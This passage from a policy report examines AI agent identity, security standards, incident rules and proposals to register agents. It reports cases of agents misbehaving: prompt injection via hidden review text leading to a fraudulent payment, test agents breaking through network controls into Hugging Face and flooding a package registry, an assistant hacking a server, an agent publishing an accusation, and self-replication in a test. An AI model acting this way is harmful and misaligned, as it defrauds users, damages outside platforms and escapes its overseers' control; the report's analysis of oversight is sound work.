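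| Access delegation: linking the agent to a particular user | B's directory names the employee it works for | E sees at most the name on the order |
| Logging and transparency: linking acts to the agent | B's log shows the agent's identifier beside each act | E's log may show only a browser session |
| Tracking data flows: recording where prompts and data came from | B can record which email or invoice led to a payment | E can't see what the agent read elsewhere |

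The last area could help with prompt injection, which the other four mostly miss. In the earlier example, hidden text on a review page led Ana's agent to pay the fraudulent shop X, even though every token was valid. If B's software had recorded that the name "shop X" came from an unknown website, a fixed rule could have required Ana's approval before the payment. Only B could apply such a rule, because no other party sees everything the agent reads.

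Booth and colleagues would do most of this work with standards that companies already have. SPIFFE could identify and authenticate agents, and SCIM could create, update and revoke their identities across systems. OAuth would handle permissions, and the related standard OpenID Connect would handle logins. They also list the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which models find and use outside tools, and Next Generation Access Control, which decides on each request based on the attributes of the user, the data and the task. Next Generation Access Control can also change its rules in response to events, so B could withdraw the invoice agent's access to payments as soon as it opened an email from an unknown sender.

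The first phase leaves out "external agents from untrusted sources". Booth and colleagues prefer uses inside organisations, which have more control over the agents and the systems they reach. Their three examples are agents that help office staff, agents that analyse security data, and agents that write and release software. Later phases could include agents that deal with the public or belong to individuals.

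This is a sensible starting point for a laboratory that needs to show working products, but it excludes situations like Amazon's when Muse arrived, or RubyGems's when it received 2,000 packages from strangers. The work could still help such platforms indirectly, because if companies controlled their own agents better, fewer agents would reach other platforms uninvited. For example, before the Hugging Face intrusion, many of OpenAI's test runs shared one credential for an internal server, which is the kind of practice the project is meant to replace.

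The paper also includes questions for its readers that remain hard to answer, such as how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. B could start the invoice agent with very little access and add permissions on request, but an employee would then have to approve each addition, and the evidence on approvals suggests that people soon stop reading the requests.

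### Consumers' agents and the ten tenets

The NCCoE received about 650 emailed responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. In the response from the Digital Chamber, a trade group, Beaudet and Rufrano recommended looking beyond uses inside companies because consumers' agents bring risks that company frameworks may not cover. NIST has since decided to look at consumer uses as well.

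In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* explained why customers' agents are harder to deal with. A company has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent, and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer, especially if they share a password. The FIDO Alliance, which develops replacements for passwords, is looking at agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but this work is at an early stage. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy to use.

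The post also warns against the common and convenient practice of giving an agent the user's account on a laptop. The agent can then do whatever the user can, and the employer can't easily keep a central list of such agents. An employee who installs OpenClaw this way at work has in effect brought an outside agent into the company, even though the computer, the account and the person all belong there.

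NIST followed this on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the ten tenets say each agent should have its own identity, separate from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should step in when the stakes are higher. The limits on an agent's actions should not depend on the agent's own choices. The system should also log those actions in a form that reveals any tampering and that the agent has no way to edit.

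NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations in company and consumer settings. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that in September the NCCoE outlined a demonstration for software development. That month, NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse.

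A consumer demonstration would only partly undo the original exclusion. It would probably suit Ana's agent, because B wants shops to recognise it and would install whatever NIST recommends. But outside agents can also come from sources that nobody trusts, and NIST has so far announced nothing specifically for platforms that face such agents.

### The initiative and the control overlays

The identity project is part of a wider NIST programme. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, published on 17 February, lists three aims: to help industry write standards for agents and secure American leadership in international standards bodies; to support open-source protocols; and to advance research on agents' security and identity. According to Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, NIST will probably coordinate the work without imposing rules,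 though its guidance may become the standard in practice.

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among commenters that basic cybersecurity practices remain relevant to AI agents but need adapting.

NIST's control overlays are supposed to do some of that adapting. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies must apply to their systems. An overlay selects controls and adjusts them for a particular use. For example, one control requires an organisation to assign managers to accounts and disable accounts it no longer needs. An overlay for agents could specify who manages the account of a sub-agent that exists for four seconds, and whether it needs an account at all.

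Five overlays are planned, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, last updated on 20 October 2026, offers only one draft, an outline from January for predictive AI, which does not cover agents. NIST had published the concept paper for the overlays in August 2025. (The new title follows an executive order of 29 September that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It doesn't mean that the overlays are only for unusually powerful systems.)

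The existing catalogue covers a little more than an organisation's own staff and software. One control requires organisations to identify and authenticate outside users and any processes acting on their behalf, which on a plain reading includes a citizen's agent that logs in to a government website. The control doesn't specify how the website should tell the agent from the citizen. An overlay could specify this, and it might have more effect than another voluntary guide because agencies must already follow the catalogue.

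### Incidents with two sides

In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI lost control of its own agents, while Hugging Face faced an outside intruder. Traditional security guidance mostly covers outside intruders. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for the problem of an organisation's own agents getting out of control, aimed mainly at organisations that train or test agents on long tasks.

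National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices introduce the term "SI control incident" for cases in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Alice's assistant, which broke into a server to book a class, would probably qualify. Ana's agent would not qualify if hidden text led it to pay shop X, because the agencies treat an action that an attacker prompted as instructed, so the fraud would count as an ordinary attack.

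The practices advise operators to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses, and to build ways to block or stop the agents quickly. They also recommend assessing the risks before a test, and starting or resuming it only when the organisation's leadership is satisfied. In July, tests resumed at OpenAI although the leaders of the response had not heard about the agents' message board. The recommendation on leadership might have helped there, but only if somebody had told the leaders about the board.

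Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave out organisations attacked by other people's agents. Parnes is an executive at a security company and has a commercial interest in customers being worried, but the complaint is mostly fair. The practices do recommend that operators give outsiders a way to report incidents. Hugging Face could have used this once it knew that the agents were OpenAI's, but RubyGems did not know whom to contact for four months.

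NIST may do more for the platforms that agents visit as it revises its general guidance on incidents. In May, it held a workshop with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can reach other services, so responders may have to withdraw the agent's permissions instead. Participants also wanted common formats for reporting incidents, and contracts that require suppliers to notify customers. A common format would have made it easier for OpenAI and Hugging Face to compare their records. Such contracts would not have helped RubyGems, because it had no contract with OpenAI covering visits by OpenAI's agents.

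According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and other harmful behaviour. It may also revise its logging guidance to cover where an AI system's data came from and what evidence investigators need.

### OWASP, ISO, ETSI and the ITU

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, lists the ten main risks of agentic applications. One is the abuse of identities and privileges, such as an agent that inherits all its user's rights. Others concern messages between agents, misplaced human trust in an agent's answers, and "rogue agents" that depart from their purpose. The list's remedies include permissions limited to one task, logs that reveal tampering, and human approval of risky acts. The list helps developers decide what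 to test, but it does not assign duties to any particular person, and no one certifies or inspects compliance with it.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires top management to assign responsibilities, and its controls include keeping event logs at least while an AI system is in use. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation follows it. But the standard has no specific requirement for an agent's identity, and an organisation may leave out a control if it can justify doing so. A certificate would therefore give shop E some reason to think that B has an orderly way to handle complaints, but would not help E recognise B's agent.

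The European standards body ETSI is more specific about security in EN 304 223, its baseline requirements for AI models and systems. An AI system should have only the permissions it needs on other systems, including systems that belong to someone else. Its operator must log the actions of the system and its users, and the standard calls for designs that let people oversee the system. These requirements would describe B's duties towards Ana's agent well, but they would give E no way to check that B has fulfilled them.

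The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has the most obvious reason to work on agents that cross borders. Biometric Update reports that the ITU's Study Group 17, which writes security standards, had 25 work items on agents by November, up from eight a year earlier. In July, the ITU launched a focus group on trust and identity for humans and agents, backed by 54 governments. The group aims to avoid the problems of digital credentials for people, which still work poorly across borders. The work also covers monitoring agents' behaviour, keeping auditable records and suspending agents. Developing countries are well represented in the study group. Of the 42 national delegations at its June meeting, 29 came from countries that borrow from the World Bank or are otherwise its clients.

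However, work items are not finished standards, and a threefold increase may partly show that the subject is fashionable. The ITU also can't decide who must follow its standards, who checks that they do, or what happens to those who don't.

The main standards and projects answer four questions as follows:

| Standard or project | Does it cover outside agents? | Does it name a responsible person? | Does it require human control? | Does it bind anyone? |
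|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's agent identity project | Not untrusted ones in the first phase; consumer uses are planned | Would trace each agent to whoever launched it | Recommends it when more is at stake | No |
| SP 800-53 and its planned agent overlays | One existing control covers software acting for outside users | Requires managers for accounts | Unclear until the agent overlays appear | The catalogue binds US federal agencies |
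| The October incident practices | Only from the side of the agent's operator | Gives the organisation's leadership a decision | Recommends ways to stop agents | No |
| OWASP's list of agent risks | Partly, as a threat to one's own agents | No | Recommends approval of risky acts | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | Yes, within the organisation that adopts it | Leaves much to the organisation | Only those that adopt it or promise to in a contract |
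| ETSI EN 304 223 | No, it addresses an AI system's own developers and operators | Assigns duties to roles, such as operator | Calls for systems that people can oversee | Only through a contract or a law that refers to it |
| The ITU's work on agents | Aims to, across borders | Not settled | Includes work on suspending agents | No, unless a country adopts it |

Web Bot Auth, the method for signing an agent's requests, covers part of the first column because a shop can check a signature without knowing the operator beforehand. It doesn't cover the next two columns. A platform that wants all four would have to combine several documents and then find a law or contract that requires the agent's operator to follow them.

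### What organisations actually do

Most organisations don't yet follow the basic advice internally, so these gaps don't matter to them yet. The figures cited earlier, that only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities while 45.6% use shared API keys, come from Gravitee's 2026 survey of more than 900 executives and technical staff. Gravitee sells software for managing APIs and agents.

Gravitee benefits if companies worry about their agents, and respondents may not know about every agent their colleagues have installed. The two figures also measure different things, so a company could belong to both groups if it registers each agent but lets several share one key. The survey is better evidence that shared keys are common than of exactly how common they are.

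Shared keys make even an internal investigation difficult. Suppose B's invoice agent and nine others use the same key, and one of them pays a fake supplier. The payment system's log shows only the key, so B can't tell which agent made the payment, and disabling the key would stop all ten. If each agent had its own credential, B could find and stop the right one within minutes.

Companies keep using shared and permanent keys largely because they are the quickest way to get an agent working. NIST observes that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where other people or programs can find them. Tools to avoid this already exist, and B can install them without anyone's permission. E can refuse to issue permanent keys to the agents that visit it, but it can't control whether ten agents share a token after they leave its website.

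Better figures on company practice would still not cover the agents that people run at home. A student who installs OpenClaw has no security department, staff directory or auditor, and is unlikely to read SP 800-53. The software's default settings matter more to that student than any of these standards. If the software created a separate, short-lived credential for each task by default, most users would follow the advice without knowing about it.

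## What governments require, and the dispute over registering agents

Unlike standards bodies, governments can impose duties on people who would rather not have them, but they have written few rules for an agent that visits somebody else's website. Five texts come closest:

| Text | Whom it binds | Main demand that bears on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's agent framework, January 2026 | Nobody; it advises organisations that deploy agents | Give each agent its own identity and make people accountable for it |
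| EU AI Act, amended in July 2026 | Companies that supply AI models and systems in the EU, and organisations that use the systems | Tell people when they are dealing with an AI; much more for high-risk uses |
| China's Implementation Opinions, May 2026 | No company directly | Explore platforms for registering agents |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most heavily trained models | Report critical incidents to the state within 15 days |
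| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The largest of those developers | Report critical incidents to the state within 72 hours |

None of them would tell shop E who runs the agent that has just ordered a wheel.

### Singapore's voluntary framework

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build the agents or buy them. IMDA calls it a living document. It has four dimensions:

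- **Assess and limit the risks in advance.** The organisation considers how much harm the agent could do and how likely that is. An agent that schedules meetings is less risky than one that emails outsiders, because a meeting is easier to undo. The organisation then restricts the agent's tools, data and freedom to plan.
- **Make humans meaningfully accountable.** Leaders, product teams, security staff and users each get defined duties, and contracts settle the duties of suppliers. People approve irreversible or unusual acts, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
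- **Use technical controls.** The organisation tests the agent before release, introduces it gradually and keeps monitoring it.
- **Enable users to act responsibly.** Users learn what the agent can do, what data it can reach and what they themselves are responsible for.

Under the first dimension, each agent should have its own identity, which the organisation may need to tie to a supervising agent, a human user or a department so that somebody is accountable. Records should show whether the agent acted independently or for a particular person. As a rule of thumb, users shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, an employee of B who can approve payments of up to €500 shouldn't be able to authorise their agent to pay €600.

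An agent that follows this rule can identify itself to its organisation, its user and other agents, but the framework doesn't mention the websites the agent visits. It does list disrupting outside systems as a risk, for example by overwhelming them with requests. So B should try to prevent a flood like the one at RubyGems, but the identity rule doesn't require B to tell the registry whom to contact.

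The framework may have more influence through purchasing. It advises organisations to check whether a supplier's product offers features such as an identity token for each agent and a log of its actions, and to give the agent a narrower task if those features are missing. If enough customers did this, suppliers would have a commercial reason to provide both.

### Agents, providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

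The EU AI Act does not define "agent". According to Nannini and colleagues, lawmakers chose to regulate AI systems in general to avoid updating the Act's definitions whenever designs changed. How the Act treats an agent depends on the field it works in, what it does to outside systems and whose rights it affects. A customer-service agent that handles refunds is usually subject only to the Act's transparency rules, but it counts as high-risk if a company uses it in decisions on credit or insurance.

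The Act treats the model inside an agent separately, so one agent can involve several companies with different duties:

| Party | Role under the Act |
|---|---|
| C, which trains the model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| B, which builds the agent and offers it to customers | Provider of an AI system |
| An employer that uses an agent designed for ranking job applicants | Deployer of a high-risk system |
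| Shop E, if it offers B's agent under its own brand | Provider |
| Ana, who uses the agent privately | Neither |

A deployer can unintentionally become a provider. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, says this can happen when a deployer puts its own brand on another company's system, substantially modifies the system, or uses it for a high-risk purpose. If an employer told B's shopping agent to rank job applicants, the employer would take on the provider's duties, though it might know little about how the agent works. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that a company can become a provider even by putting its own branding on an in-house chatbot.

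Agents that keep changing are harder to fit into these roles. Nannini and colleagues find it hard to distinguish expected adaptation from substantial modification. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

### The duty to disclose an AI

Article 50 of the Act requires providers of AI systems designed to interact with people to ensure that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The requirement applies whatever the system's risk class. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

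If Ana's agent bargains with E's staff by email, B should make sure the staff know they are writing to an AI. If the agent only fills in E's order form, it probably isn't interacting directly with anyone, even though an employee later packs the wheel. Where the duty applies, E's staff learn that the sender is an AI but not who runs it.

Providers must also put a machine-readable mark on text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. A reliable mark could have shown RubyGems that an AI had written a package, but not whose AI it was. Organisations may also have to label some published text, though according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, this apparently applies only to fully automated text that no person has reviewed.

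### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the timetable:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring and manipulative techniques |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers, which the European Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026 |
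| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties under Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks for generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts |

Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. An employer that uses an agent to rank applicants therefore has another year before the Act's rules on human oversight apply. High-risk systems already on the market by then are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Agents may not stay exempt for long, since companies update them often.

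### China's Implementation Opinions

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other national authorities issued guidelines on AI agents, called Implementation Opinions. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) includes a full translation. The guidelines are meant to promote agents in areas from farming to the courts while keeping them under control. They call for a clear division between decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's permission, and those an agent may make itself, and for users to keep the final say.

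One item calls on the authorities to "explore" registration platforms for agents. Such a platform would manage agents' digital identities, help people find agents and list what each agent can do. It would also let people look up an agent's developer, deployment, protocols and compliance certificates.

The list doesn't include the operator or the principal. This would hardly matter for B's agent, because B is both developer and operator. But a search for a copy of OpenClaw might lead only to the volunteers who wrote the software, who don't know who is running that copy. The item also doesn't specify who would register an agent, or whether registration would be required.

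Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* (2026) describes the Opinions as policy guidance, and the item on registration sets no deadline or penalty. Stricter duties are more likely in sensitive sectors, where regulators are to decide which uses to allow and to apply measures such as filing requirements, tests and recalls. For entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely mostly on self-assessment, platforms' own rules and industry self-regulation.

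China has separate rules on humanlike AI services. They took effect on 15 July, and ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable customised features of their chatbots before then, according to *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026).

A compulsory register for agents may still follow. In June, China's market regulator released a national standard on connecting agents across platforms. Anews' *China designing identity management system for AI agents* (2026) reports that the standard has seven parts, including one on identity codes, and aims for a single identity system for all agents. China's plan for 2026 to 2030 also calls for specific rules on agents and standards for their identifiers. But according to Biometric Update, it doesn't yet settle how an agent would prove its identity or its authority to act for someone.

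### Incident reports in California and New York

SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold meant to include only the most powerful models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report within 72 hours.

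Whether either law would have made OpenAI report the RubyGems flood depends on what counts as an incident. SB 53 lists four kinds, and New York's definition is largely the same:

| Kind of incident, in short | RubyGems | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals or alters a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury | No | No |
| A catastrophic risk causes actual harm; such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No | No |
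| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No known injury | No known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Probably not | Arguable |

The agents at RubyGems may have deceived the registry, but SB 53 refers to deceiving the developer. The Hugging Face agents come closer to fitting the law because they got round OpenAI's restrictions on network access. The law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but a hacking test is not obviously that kind of test. OpenAI could still argue that the agents broke through its controls without deceiving anyone.

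So probably neither law would have required a report about RubyGems. Even if one had, the report would have gone to the state, and RubyGems might have learned nothing from it. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services is due to publish only anonymised summaries, once a year from 2027.

The deadlines also start only when the developer learns of the incident. A 72-hour rule that covered the Australian health portal incident would have cut OpenAI's reporting delay from 30 days to three, but OpenAI would have taken just as long to find out what its agent had done.

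An earlier version of RAISE, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, was somewhat broader. Its list of incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The RubyGems flood might have involved a model acting this way, but it probably would not have been evidence of such a risk.

To help platforms, a rule would need a lower threshold and a different recipient. It could require any company to notify a system's owner within a few days of learning that its agent has entered or disrupted that system without permission. This seems feasible, since OpenAI has already sent such notices to many organisations.

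California has other ways to act against a developer. On 16 November, it sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. The state alleges that OpenAI tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety.

### The argument for compulsory registration

Incident reports depend on a developer recognising its own agent. A compulsory register is supposed to let victims find the responsible party themselves. In outline, the argument is:

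1. When an agent causes harm, somebody must answer for it.
2. Victims can find that party only through an identifier.
3. Therefore, every agent must have an identifier.

*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that agents should have to be registered before they engage in any significant economic activity. The register would link each agent to a legal person and to a record, made in advance, of what the agent may do. The paper's reason is that a known owner may deny having foreseen what the agent did, while an unknown owner may have died, gone out of business or hidden. Companies, road vehicles and ships on international voyages already have to register. Registration doesn't prevent every accident, but it puts a responsible party on record. The paper promotes its own design for such a register, so it is not a neutral source.

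The EU AI Act sets a small precedent for registering agents. It requires providers of systems for the high-risk uses in Annex III to register themselves and their systems in an EU database before putting the systems on the market. But the database lists products, not the individual agents that customers run, and most agents probably fall outside Annex III. New York requires large developers, but not their agents, to be registered with the state.

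The claim that somebody must answer for harm is the easiest to accept, though it has exceptions. When ten thousand shopping agents drive up the price of a product, perhaps nobody has done anything wrong. A compensation fund can pay a victim even if nobody finds the agent's owner. But most victims would rather claim from the party that caused the harm, and identifying that party can prevent another incident.

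Victims can find that party without an identifier. Network addresses led researchers from DseWiki to OpenAI, and Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server. An identifier would make the search faster. If the RubyGems packages had carried a registered identifier for OpenAI, the registry could have contacted the company on the first day instead of waiting four months. But OpenAI's agents worked through newly opened accounts, and RubyGems didn't ask for a registration number, so registration would have helped only if the agents had presented the number anyway.

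Even if identifiers are useful, it doesn't follow that every agent should have to carry one. That depends on whom the rule would reach and how much it would burden everyone else.

### Unregistered wrongdoers

Fraudsters won't register their agents, or will register them with someone else's identity documents. *Law at the Speed of AI* replies that registered parties could refuse to deal with unregistered agents. An unregistered agent could still break into computers, but it would have more trouble selling its work, renting a server or buying data. It would gain less from staying unregistered as more companies refused to deal with such agents.

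The paper applies this to agents that copy themselves. It cites a simplified test by Anthropic in which each machine was trivially easy to break into. An openly available model spread to all eight machines in a network in four of five trials. A register would not stop that spread, but it could cut the copies off from honest suppliers. The paper therefore recommends starting registration early, before many unregistered agents are in use.

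This reply works only if a website can tell that its visitor is an agent. An agent that uses an ordinary browser from a home connection looks much like a person. To keep unregistered agents out reliably, E would have to ask every visitor for a registration number or proof that they are human. Ana would then have to prove she was human whenever she shopped without her agent. The rule would in practice impose an identity check on everyone, which is probably the strongest reason not to apply it to the whole web.

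### Anonymous speech

A nurse who discovers that her hospital falsifies records might have an agent remove patients' names from the documents, post the documents on a forum and answer journalists' questions. If the agent must carry a registered identifier, anyone who can search the register can identify her. She could do the same work by hand without registering, so the rule would burden her for using an agent.

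In the United States, such a rule could also conflict with the constitutional protection of anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. It is unclear how far that protection would extend to text an agent wrote and posted.

Defenders of registration can answer that the register needn't show names. *Law at the Speed of AI* would keep names out of the register's visible entries and leave out the content of an agent's dealings. A court could order a name released when somebody had a serious claim. That would protect the nurse from her hospital unless someone hacked the register, but it would do little for someone who exposes wrongdoing by the government that controls the register.

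Scott Shambaugh's case is an argument against exempting speech. The agent that attacked him published an accusation about him while its operator stayed anonymous, but it spent none of his money and broke into nothing. A rule that exempted speech would not help him. He would still have only the ordinary legal route of asking a court to make GitHub disclose what it knows about the account. That route is slow, but it lets a judge weigh his complaint before anyone loses their anonymity.

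### Small developers and other countries

The burden of registration depends largely on what has to be registered. Suppose B's agents place a million orders a month and start five sub-agents for each order. If B must register every sub-agent, it makes five million entries a month, most of them for software that has already stopped running. If B registers once as an operator, it makes one entry and can keep the details in its own log.

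A student who runs OpenClaw could probably manage one short form. Filing a new description whenever the agent changed would be much harder, since some people rotate between several models. Legislators can adjust duties to an operator's size. The amended AI Act reduces registration and documentation for companies with up to 750 employees and €150 million in revenue, according to The Decoder. But lighter duties for small operators also give dishonest operators a reason to stay small or split into several companies.

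*Law at the Speed of AI* describes a three-tier scheme for registering agents by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration adds facts such as the agent's purpose, its level of autonomy and the party responsible for it, and brings some legal protection in return. Full registration also requires a bond (money set aside for claims) and a procedure for disputes. The legal protection gives honest operators a reason to register, but it also means victims give up part of their claims in exchange for knowing whom to pursue.

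An operator could register its agent in a country with lenient rules, as shipowners can with their vessels. Cooley (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act already applies to foreign companies that offer AI in the EU, so the EU could insist on its own register. But an operator with customers in fifty countries might then need fifty registrations, unless the countries recognised one another's. The EU would also have to decide what to do about agents from countries with no register. Refusing them would punish honest customers for their government's inaction, but admitting them would let wrongdoers avoid registration by claiming to be from one of those countries.

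### Registering agents that spend money or hold accounts

A narrower rule would cover only agents that spend money. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes one such design, by Avishka Wickramaratna, in which the agent's registered permissions set its spending limit, the kinds of assets it may hold, whether it may borrow or delegate, and when its authority expires. If D could check these permissions, it could refuse a payment of €180 when Ana's limit was €120.

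Most of the objections are weaker here. The nurse's agent spends nothing, so she could stay anonymous. Payment companies already have to verify their customers' identities, and they could refuse to serve an agent service whose operator had not registered, wherever it was based. A spending threshold, such as €500 a month, would exempt most students. An agent could still enter Ana's ordinary card number on a shop's website without D noticing, but her bank would know whose card it was. A register would do little about an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet unless exchanges and stablecoin issuers also checked for registration.

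Extending the rule to every agent that holds an account would cover the RubyGems flood, but it would also cover forums, email and social media, so the nurse would then have to register. It seems better to let platforms decide based on what an account can do. A discussion forum has less reason to require a registered operator than RubyGems, which distributes code that strangers install on their computers. RubyGems could reasonably require automated publishers to name a registered operator while letting anyone download packages anonymously.

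Any register should list operators rather than individual agents, because an operator can be sued and its entry stays valid when it changes the model or starts another copy. The register would still not cover agents that publish through accounts opened in a person's name. In the RubyGems case, requiring OpenAI to tell RubyGems as soon as it recognised its agents' work would probably have helped more than a register.

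### International proposals

Rules on agents that operate across borders would work better if countries agreed on them, but the main diplomatic proposals of autumn 2026 barely address agent identity. On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched one of the two proposals described by Biometric Update, A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which 22 leaders signed. The signatories call for compulsory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. These demands mainly concern the most powerful models and their developers. The United States and China, where most of those developers are based, did not sign.

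Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards. He insisted that humans stay in control and accountable, and suggested starting with comparable tests and cross-border incident reports. He cited the ITU as a model for technical standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for verification. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the UN General Assembly to start negotiations.

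The work that deals most directly with identity is more technical, such as the specifications that the ITU's focus group is preparing. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) also includes "traceable identity" among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including China and the United States, but describes itself as a scientific agreement, not a policy document. In July, China's Cyberspace Administration proposed its own global initiative on trust and interoperability between agents, according to MLex's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for trusted, interoperable AI agents* (2026).

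None of these bodies could make an operator identify its agent, so that would be up to national governments. The proposed convention leaves open whether an international body would have its own enforcement powers and whether countries would accept each other's evaluations. The UN General Assembly is due to discuss responsible AI informally on 15 December, ahead of a larger meeting in May 2027.
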